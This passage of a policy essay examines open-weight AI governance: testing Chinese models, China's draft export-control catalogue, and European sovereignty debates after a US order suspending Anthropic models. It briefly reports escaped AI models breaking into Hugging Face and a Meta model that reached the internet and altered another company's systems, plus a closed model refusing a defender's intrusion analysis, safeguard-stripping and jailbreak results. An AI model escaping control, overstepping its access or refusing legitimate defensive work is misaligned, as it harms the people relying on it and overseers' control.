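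The industry letter assumes that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. The evidence so far favours his view for organisations that are slow to fix security flaws, but the question is still open for well-defended ones.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The other side's favourite example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by two escaped OpenAI models, which OpenAI did not notice at the time. Hugging Face's staff needed to work out what the intruders had done from a record of the intrusion. A closed American model treated the request as a hacking attempt and refused to analyse the data. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers and successfully used it to analyse the intrusion and respond.

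Accounts of the refusal differ. The Just Security article on market access mentions only one closed model and says its name is undisclosed. The Brookings account says two Claude models refused much of the work, which implies that they did some of it.

The case shows that safeguards can lock out a defender in an emergency, and that a model on the defender's own servers is useful when that happens. I don't think it shows that the model had to be open. A closed developer can vet defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But that only helps organisations that enrolled before they were attacked, whereas a company can download an open model during a break-in without asking anyone.

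The Hugging Face case also doesn't show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The intruders were closed models, so the case includes a benefit of open weights and none of their harms. The break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker used a DeepSeek model, include a harm and none of the benefits. It would be silly to count one case against the other. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse its requests, and it would not have refused the intruder's either.

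### Biology is different

A few months' warning helps much less in biology than in software, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

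If Amodei is right about this, the threshold for biology should be lower than for hacking. The argument that defenders will have the same model is much weaker in biology, because defenders must wait for trials and factories, and a better model speeds up only part of that work.

The evidence on what open models can do is thinner for biology than for hacking. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model also refused none of the tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a cruder demonstration, in which a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed that he wanted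 to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct or went beyond what a library would provide.

Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports from before mid-2025. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that a user still needed substantial expertise. The National Academies of Sciences, which concentrated on specialised design tools, were fairly calm, while RAND looked at general models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. Models have improved a great deal since, so the reassuring findings may be out of date.

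Current evidence indicates that leading open models know a lot of biology and will share it. It does not show that a novice could make a weapon with their help, because growing and handling a virus takes laboratory skill that written tests do not measure. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss came closer to measuring this risk, and the model fell short of the danger level. Someone should repeat those tests on each new open model, with the safeguards removed.

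### Testing a developer in another country

The British government's AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have shown that they can test a Chinese model before its weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it released the weights. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks built around flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

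The assessment also shows the limits of such testing. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber evaluations. They did not report on biology. They had no power to delay the release, and Moonshot went ahead on schedule.

A foreign developer's consent to testing matters less after a model's weights are published, since anyone can then download them and test them thoroughly. A bad result comes too late to prevent the release, but it can still help an American cloud company decide whether to host the model. Making market access depend on a test is therefore more practical than it first sounds. MacCarthy adds that the prospect of losing the American market would give China a reason to cooperate earlier.

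Judging models by capability requires someone to test them quickly. The Just Security article on restrictions says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. The article argues that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. Cloud companies have not filled the gap. Microsoft is the only large host to have said publicly that it tested a specific Chinese model, and its documentation now leaves safety evaluation of such models to customers.

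Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body like the one that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A bill in Congress would have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. Either could test American developers well enough. The Just Security article on market access recommends a neutral international agency for Chinese ones. That agency would be the fairest tester but, I suspect, the slowest to set up.

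### What a test is worth after fine-tuning

Testers examine one version of an open-weight model, and users can change it afterwards. Users hardly need to change GLM-5.3 to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is Anthropic's comparison of its own models with a competitor's, but it is consistent with the House committees' finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were cheap to remove.

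MacCarthy disagrees with people who conclude that testing open models is pointless, arguing that users can strip the safeguards from closed models too and that a safeguard's weakness is no reason to leave it out. This is a fair defence of having safeguards, but it doesn't help a tester decide whether a model is safe to publish, because a pass that depends on safeguards is very little evidence of safety once users remove them.

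It is better to remove them first and test what is left. AISI names full-access audits, in which testers have the weights, as one of the two most important techniques for open models. The other is choosing training data carefully, so that the model has fewer dangerous abilities to uncover. Even after a full-access audit, there is some risk that a richer group will later add abilities the testers did not find. No agency could retest each of the more than 100,000 models that developers have derived from Qwen.

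Testing this way can still lead to stricter treatment of open models, which is awkward for people who want open and closed models treated alike. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one is closed and the other is open. A regulator might reasonably approve the closed model because its developer can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible, and reject the open one because it has no such protection after release. This difference disappears below the danger threshold, where most open models are and where Amodei would leave them alone. Near the frontier, judging by capability is less strict on Chinese models than Cotton's policy would be, but it may be stricter on open models than the signatories of the industry letter would like.

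### The exemption from the American review

The voluntary American review is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, which lets the government examine powerful new models for national-security risks for up to 30 days before launch. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but, according to Fortune (2026), did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted changes. MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses has to worry about export controls.

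It is unclear which open-weight models are exempt. Hess says the exemption covers only American companies' models, while MacCarthy takes it to cover Chinese ones too. The difference may be small in practice, because the Chinese developer Moonshot has little reason to volunteer for an American government review.

Meta's models show how oddly the exemption could work. During a security test, its closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing the newer model from the tests the older one would face, and it is hard to disagree. A developer could avoid the 30-day wait by publishing a model's weights, which it can never undo.

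## China's case for open weights and its move towards export control

Chinese officials could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but allowed all three. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on large AI models, with an easy route for developers that publish their weights. What Beijing gains from open release helps explain this exception.

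### What Beijing gains

One reason is a shortage of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. They also report that America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion.

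When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers elsewhere improve it for free. Users also run it on their own machines, so a company with few chips does not have to serve them all. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes this as placing the cost of computing on the countries that adopt the models.

But open release does not give Moonshot more chips for training its next model. It lets the company do more with a small stock of chips, but does not close the gap. Liang's two-year figure is also much larger than the three months Raschka measured between the best open and closed models. Liang was talking about computing power, and was speaking to investors whose money would buy more of it.

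Open weights help Chinese chip makers too. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard to move to another company's chips. Once a model's weights are public, Huawei's engineers can find where it runs slowly on Huawei's chips and rewrite the underlying software, without asking the model's developer. Liang says Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage in software. The hardware is still well behind, since it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and production is limited.

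Chinese developers also publish weights because foreign customers distrust their APIs, as Li Zixuan of Zhipu (Z.ai) found in the United States. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff.

Chinese scholars also argue for open weights on grounds of domestic security. In May, at a discussion held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Peking University scholar Gu Lingyun called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A Chinese bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country, but its developer could still cut the bank off. A bank, a ministry or the army that has the weights can run the model offline and fine-tune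 it on secret material.

This explains why the Chinese army wants weights, but not why everyone else should have them, since a developer could give the army a private copy under contract. The case for publishing them has to rest on the other benefits, including influence abroad.

### The offer to developing countries

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". During the conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai and is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI.

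Cheung and Wang compare China's open-weight models with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade ago to finance development. A country has to wait for project approval to get a loan from the bank, but it can download Kimi K3 today.

American policy had just made China's offer more attractive. A June order cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's latest models. The order has since been reversed, but Zweifel-Keegan cites a Politico report that it unnerved executives whom the Commerce Department was asking to sell American AI abroad. A government that relied on one of those models could see the appeal of open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

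In return for sharing open models, China hopes other countries will adopt its technical standards and governance norms. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, calls this "using technology to carry rules". In an article written with Xu Lei, Zhang argues that countries which receive high-quality open models as a public good will "naturally accept" the standards and norms that come with them. Zhang considers this more persuasive than exporting the rules by themselves.

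Some of this could happen through administrative habit. If a health ministry builds its first AI system on Qwen, its engineers may learn Alibaba's tools, its safety tests may follow Alibaba's formats, and its next tender may require a compatible system. Zweifel-Keegan therefore doubts how much autonomy adopters will gain.

However, the ministry can also fine-tune Qwen to remove the Chinese government's preferred answers, and it can replace the model later. Using the weights does not oblige it to adopt a Chinese law. Zhang's argument is more convincing if the new organisation also trains the ministry's staff and writes the standards they use.

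### Tiered governance

Xi's speech supported openness without promising to publish everything. Webster points out that Xi listed "four views" on AI, with openness first and security and controllability second, and that the speech ended with a call to guard against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

Chinese scholars have proposed managing the tension by sorting models into tiers. At the May discussion, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three:

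- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file a record with the regulator and could then release it.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or its developers would open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the part about vulnerabilities would rule out many good coding models, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers.

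A senior engineer at Zhipu was less worried, telling Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. But an attacker can rent a server for an afternoon, and the British tests in July showed how cheap an attempt with an open model can be.

Webster suggests that a serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen, might persuade Beijing to stop releases, though officials could require safer training data instead. They may also feel they have time, since American developers will probably meet new dangers some months earlier. Political dissent is an unlikely trigger, because the authorities already watch the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise.

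Officials discussed restrictions with companies in closed-door talks, which Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates to June. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the talks were about whether to limit overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

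### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it. According to 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), 23 of these are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26.

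The main AI entries are these:

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Those trained on "important data"; the core technology of models above any one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set levels, such as planning tasks of 20 or more steps with a given accuracy |
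| Hacking | Technology for generating and mutating malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of advanced chips; technology for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators |

In Chinese law, core data is the information most closely tied to national security and the economy, and important data is a broader, less sensitive class. The data rules apply to models of any size, so a small model that predicts faults in the power grid might need a licence even if a much larger chatbot does not.

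The three thresholds for models are 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), and a place among the world's ten most capable models. 荣 (2026) applies them to particular models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Wind Window. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the top ten, which is enough on its own.

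The size threshold can catch models that the compute threshold misses. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, and the model has 3 trillion parameters but uses only 60 billion of them for each token. Training would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a seventh of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

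A developer could avoid both thresholds with a smaller, more efficient model, but the top-ten rule would still apply if the model was good enough. An unchanged model can drop out of the top ten within months, and its rank may depend on whether officials compare models on coding, mathematics or something else.

The exceptions matter more for open weights than the thresholds do. A commerce ministry spokesperson set them out in a question-and-answer statement, published in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

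- Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is outside the controls.
- So is access through an API, an app, a website or online software, and so are lightweight models that run on a user's own device.
- Developers that export AI technology by making it open source would get automatic licences or similar treatment, so that they could go ahead more or less as soon as they had declared the export.
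- Running a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

The spokesperson also promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, when they share technology, train people or write rules together. This is somewhat at odds with the government's account of its own policy. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, contrasts China's objective technical standards with an American habit of sorting countries into camps. The same article lists the benefits for the organisation's members. Membership may be open to many countries, but those outside it would still get worse terms.

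A registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry. This applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that were already under way on that date. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

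The public could comment until 15 November. The interim registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect, for which the ministries set no date. They put the previous revision out for comment in early January 2025 and finished it on 15 July, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). At the same pace, the new catalogue would be ready around the end of April 2027, but the previous revision was much smaller, with one addition, three removals and one change. The difference in scale also makes it hard to accept the ministry's description of the new draft as routine.

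### What the draft would mean for three releases

Kimi K3 is the easiest case because Moonshot published its weights in July. The exclusion for public technology therefore applies, even though the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it well over the threshold. An American insurer that already runs the model can keep using it, and a cloud company that hosts it can keep doing so. The exclusion does not cover what Moonshot has kept private, so Moonshot would have to check the catalogue before selling its unpublished training methods to a foreign company.

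If Moonshot wanted to publish a new model with 3 trillion parameters, it would have to register under the interim rules. The form has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export, which don't suit a free file that anyone can download. Even so, according to the CCTV account, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates that report to 22 October, six days after the rule began. The companies' registration suggests that officials regard publishing weights as an export, even when nobody pays.

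Under the final catalogue, Moonshot would need an automatic licence instead, provided the model was not in the prohibited group. Hacking ability is the most likely reason a model would be prohibited. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyberattack without help, and anyone can download it. If officials apply the ban on malicious-code technology only to purpose-built tools, Z.ai could publish a successor to GLM-5.3. If they apply it to any model with that ability, they could stop most frontier releases without changing the rule on open source. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a sensible precaution under either interpretation.

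In the last case, Moonshot offers the new model only through its API. If the servers are in China, the weights never leave the country, and Moonshot needs neither a licence nor a registration. If it copies the weights to its own servers in Singapore to give customers faster answers, it is deploying the model overseas and would need an automatic licence.

| What Moonshot does | Interim rules since 16 October | If the draft becomes final |
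|---|---|---|
| Leaves Kimi K3's weights online | Nothing to register | Outside the controls |
| Publishes a new frontier model | Registers first | Automatic licence, unless the model is in the prohibited group |
| Offers the new model by API from China | Nothing to register | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Registers if this involves licensing the technology for use abroad | Automatic licence possible |
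| Sells a private copy to a German bank | Registers first | Applies for a licence, which officials can refuse |

The German bank faces the most difficulty. Moonshot could more easily release the model to the whole world than sell the bank a private copy. That seems perverse if the aim is to keep powerful models out of foreign hands, but less so if the aim is to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology that nobody else has.

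荣 traces part of the policy to one such case, that of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Registration when a company comes under foreign control would have alerted the ministry before such a deal went through.

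The draft also gives developers a small incentive to keep their models closed, since offering a model through an API from China requires no paperwork. Registration is unlikely to change many decisions by itself, but it adds to the commercial reasons Alibaba and others already have for holding back their best models.

### Whether China is closing the door

In October, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) raised the possibility that China is starting to restrict open-weight releases, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Beijing may instead have put in writing a policy under which most releases stay open. The draft can support both views because it gives officials a way to stop releases but directs them to allow nearly all of them.

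The July reports are the best reason to expect China to restrict foreign access to its models. Officials were then considering limits on the most advanced ones, whether open or closed. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* relayed a Financial Times report that these ideas could enter the next revision of the catalogue. Any officials who wanted much tighter controls may try again.

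But the draft is much milder than those discussions suggested. It does not restrict API access, and it offers automatic licences for open release. Officials had also asked companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, but the draft gives automatic licences to Chinese companies that have chips made abroad. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天, a state-run account, that the ministries had revised some of the AI entries as the industry developed and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The account has an incentive to sound reassuring, but the text of the draft supports it on these points.

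Catherine Thorbecke's column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. This is probably the best description so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after registration began, so the new procedure cannot have delayed it for long.

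The final catalogue will provide better evidence. The closing-door view will be much harder to defend if the catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases at every level of capability. A new exception for the most capable models, or a broad definition of malicious-code technology, would support that view.

The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights will also be informative. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights eleven days later, before anyone had to register. If several developers begin to take months, officials are probably reviewing the models, whatever the licence is called.

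A company's decision to stop publishing will be harder to interpret. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its API, which Webster thinks it did for business reasons. It resumed publishing its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Anyone who took the Qwen 3.6 decision as a sign of state policy would have been wrong within months. It would be stronger evidence of state policy if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped publishing at about the same time, because they have no cloud business like Alibaba's to protect.

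China's support for open release would face its hardest test after a serious attack with a Chinese open model, particularly an attack on China itself. Officials could then move a technology from the restricted group to the prohibited one, withdraw the automatic licences, or keep the licences and require safer training data. The ministries published their draft after the South Korean bank attacks, and it still favoured open release.

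## What sovereignty means to states and companies that want their own models

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Politicians in France, Britain and the Netherlands responded by calling for AI sovereignty. The term has no settled meaning, and *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo written with the Carnegie Endowment, calls it "politically potent but analytically ambiguous".

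People use the word "sovereignty" for at least five aims. A foreign open-weight model serves some of these aims much better than others. One example is a Polish tax office that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers.

| Aim | What the tax office wants | Whether Qwen provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from a foreign cut-off | No other government can stop the system | Yes, for the copy it already has |
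| Control of data | Taxpayers' records stay on its own servers | Yes |
| Domestic industry | Polish or European companies earn the money and gain the skills | Only in hosting and fine-tuning |
| Cultural and linguistic fit | The model writes good Polish and knows Polish tax law | Probably, after fine-tuning |
| Independence from a supplier | It can change models without losing what it has built | Partly, since it must repeat the fine-tuning and testing |

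The memo suggests that "AI agency", a country's ability to carry out choices in its own interest, is a better name than "sovereignty" for what most governments want. Few people think complete self-sufficiency is feasible.

### How the meaning changes with the speaker

The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) came out nine days before the American order. It defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing dependence and resisting foreign interference. This requires homegrown industry, a wider choice of suppliers, control of important data, and leadership in technical standards. The Commission says it does not want isolation or protectionism. The definition covers almost every aim in the table, so it does little to help a public buyer choose between a good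 American model and a weaker European one.

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on the same day. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, counted the uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in its 129 pages. But the proposal sets four levels of assurance for cloud services used by public bodies, and these are more precise than the definition. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), from level 2 upwards an independent auditor would check, among other things, whether all staff are in the EU and whether the provider may train models on data its service generates. Inside Global Tech (2026) explains that level 3 bars anyone outside the EU from controlling the provider, with an exception for some associated countries, and that level 4 removes the exception and requires the provider to show that no foreign entity controls the design, development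 or maintenance of its software.

If "software" includes models, a European cloud service built on an open-weight model such as Qwen or Llama would probably fail Level 4, even though neither Alibaba nor Meta could switch the model off. American cloud companies could still serve the lower two levels, where most public demand is. But the law firm William Fry says they cannot reach the top two without major restructuring, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under American control.

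In the American industry letter of July, sovereignty mainly means ownership. According to Microsoft's copy of the letter, what companies learn and build with open models will "drive American sovereignty and prosperity". In a broader statement reported by Fortune, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that open models "enable sovereignty", without saying whose. The broader meaning suits a company that sells chips in many countries.

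The American government's export programme promotes American chips, cloud services and models together as a "stack". A country that buys the stack gets capable AI and perhaps a data centre on its own soil, but it still depends on American suppliers. It most needs a believable promise of continued access. Stanford FSI's memo reports that other countries often do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that the government's tools for promoting the stack, such as the Export-Import Bank, are hard to use effectively.

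Chinese scholars such as Gu Lingyun are thinking mainly of domestic security, and a French official in charge of hospitals could make much the same argument. But the Chinese state also wants control over what its companies export, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that the American government has now adopted a similar view.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, only three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

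At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The company complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and said that a narrow way around the safeguards should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

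The administration and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the problem was. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond to them seriously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the order denied Europeans a capability they could still get from a Chinese company.

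Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Lutnick posted that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

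Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often than before. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to such commitments, according to DW.

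The legal basis of the order is doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to Canadians and Danes as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable users receive only answers, not the weights or the code. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export-control chief told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

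None of this helped customers at the time. The order took effect immediately, and the government withdrew it a week after the lawsuit began. A foreign company with a good legal argument could still have lost access to the model for eighteen days.

### How Europe reacted

Politicians who agree on little else described the order in similar terms. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, called AI an infrastructure "that others can unplug". *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) also quotes two far-right leaders. Jordan Bardella wanted faster support for the French developer Mistral, and Geert Wilders wanted Fable 5 back but also wanted the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. The return of Fable 5 on 1 July did not meet their shared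 demand for homegrown models.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also called the episode another reason to strengthen European technology.

Executives were worried too, though many had a commercial interest in the issue. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that before that weekend "almost nobody" had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. Arno Schäfer, whose Finnish company UpCloud competes with the American clouds, called sovereignty a question of business continuity. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) also reports survey figures from another cloud company, CUDO Compute. In Britain, 46% of organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to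 keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty.

The order probably did less immediate damage than the alarm over it suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have built much on it, and they could go back to an older Claude model the same evening. The larger effect was on expectations, because a similar order could cover a model that a company has used for two years, with no more warning.

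European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access to them through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the government whatever it had promised its customers. The trade threats might work, but Stanford FSI's memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its suppliers find alternatives.

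### What a running system depends on

A company that had downloaded an open-weight model before 12 June could have kept using it, because the developer could not cut off access to the company's copy. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, says open weights are "mechanically" good for sovereignty, and adds that running a model on one's own machines replaces per-token charges with a predictable computing bill.

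That argument covers the weights, but a working system needs other things too. Suppose a German insurer is choosing between Claude through Anthropic's API, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, and one of Mistral's open-weight models on a cloud owned and run by Europeans.

| What the system needs | Claude through an API | Kimi on the insurer's servers | Mistral on a European cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
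| Weights | Anthropic or Washington can cut off access within hours | Nobody can withdraw the copy | The cloud company can stop hosting the model, but the insurer can run a copy elsewhere |
| Licence | Anthropic can close the account under its terms | Moonshot can sue over a breach; Berlin or Brussels can ban the use | Mistral can sue over a breach, in a European court |
| Chips | Anthropic and its cloud partners have to find them | Installed chips keep working; Washington can block replacements | The same, though the cloud company has to deal with it |
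| Data centre | Anthropic's cloud partners can fail or drop it | The insurer's landlord or power company | The cloud company |
| Updates | Anthropic decides when models change or retire | Moonshot can stop publishing, or Beijing can stop it | Mistral can close its models, fail or sell itself |
| Staff | Anthropic's engineers do most of the work | The insurer's own engineers, who can leave | The cloud company's engineers and a few of the insurer's |

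The US government can stop the whole Claude service at its source. The French council notes that hosting data in France may help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

With Kimi, the remaining threats would take effect much more slowly. If Washington stopped selling advanced chips to Germany, the insurer's existing servers would run until they wore out, giving it several years to find replacements. If Moonshot stopped publishing, the insurer would notice when the next model failed to appear. Even with open weights, the insurer would still depend on American chips, and Europe produces only about 10% of the world's semiconductors. But a disruption would unfold over months or years instead of an evening, so the insurer could plan for it.

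Staffing may be the weakest part of the insurer's plan to run a model on its own servers. If only two engineers understand the system, the insurer is more likely to lose the use of it because one resigns than because the Chinese government issues an order. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy in advanced AI engineering. It adds that open-weight models come without the compliance and safety tools that closed developers provide, so adopters have to build these or buy them from several suppliers.

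On paper, Mistral on a European cloud offers the most sovereignty, since almost everyone who could interrupt it is subject to European law. But the centre puts Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, and says they cost more per token. Some of them are also closed, and using those would bring back the dependence on a single developer. The cloud must also be European-owned. Three American companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and an American order can still reach a data centre that one of them owns in Frankfurt.

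Public buyers already have a longer version of this list. In *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), the European Commission describes scoring bidders for a €180 million contract on 48 criteria, under headings such as supply chain, legal jurisdiction and operations. It awarded the contract to four providers in April and encourages private companies to use the same criteria.

### What states have built

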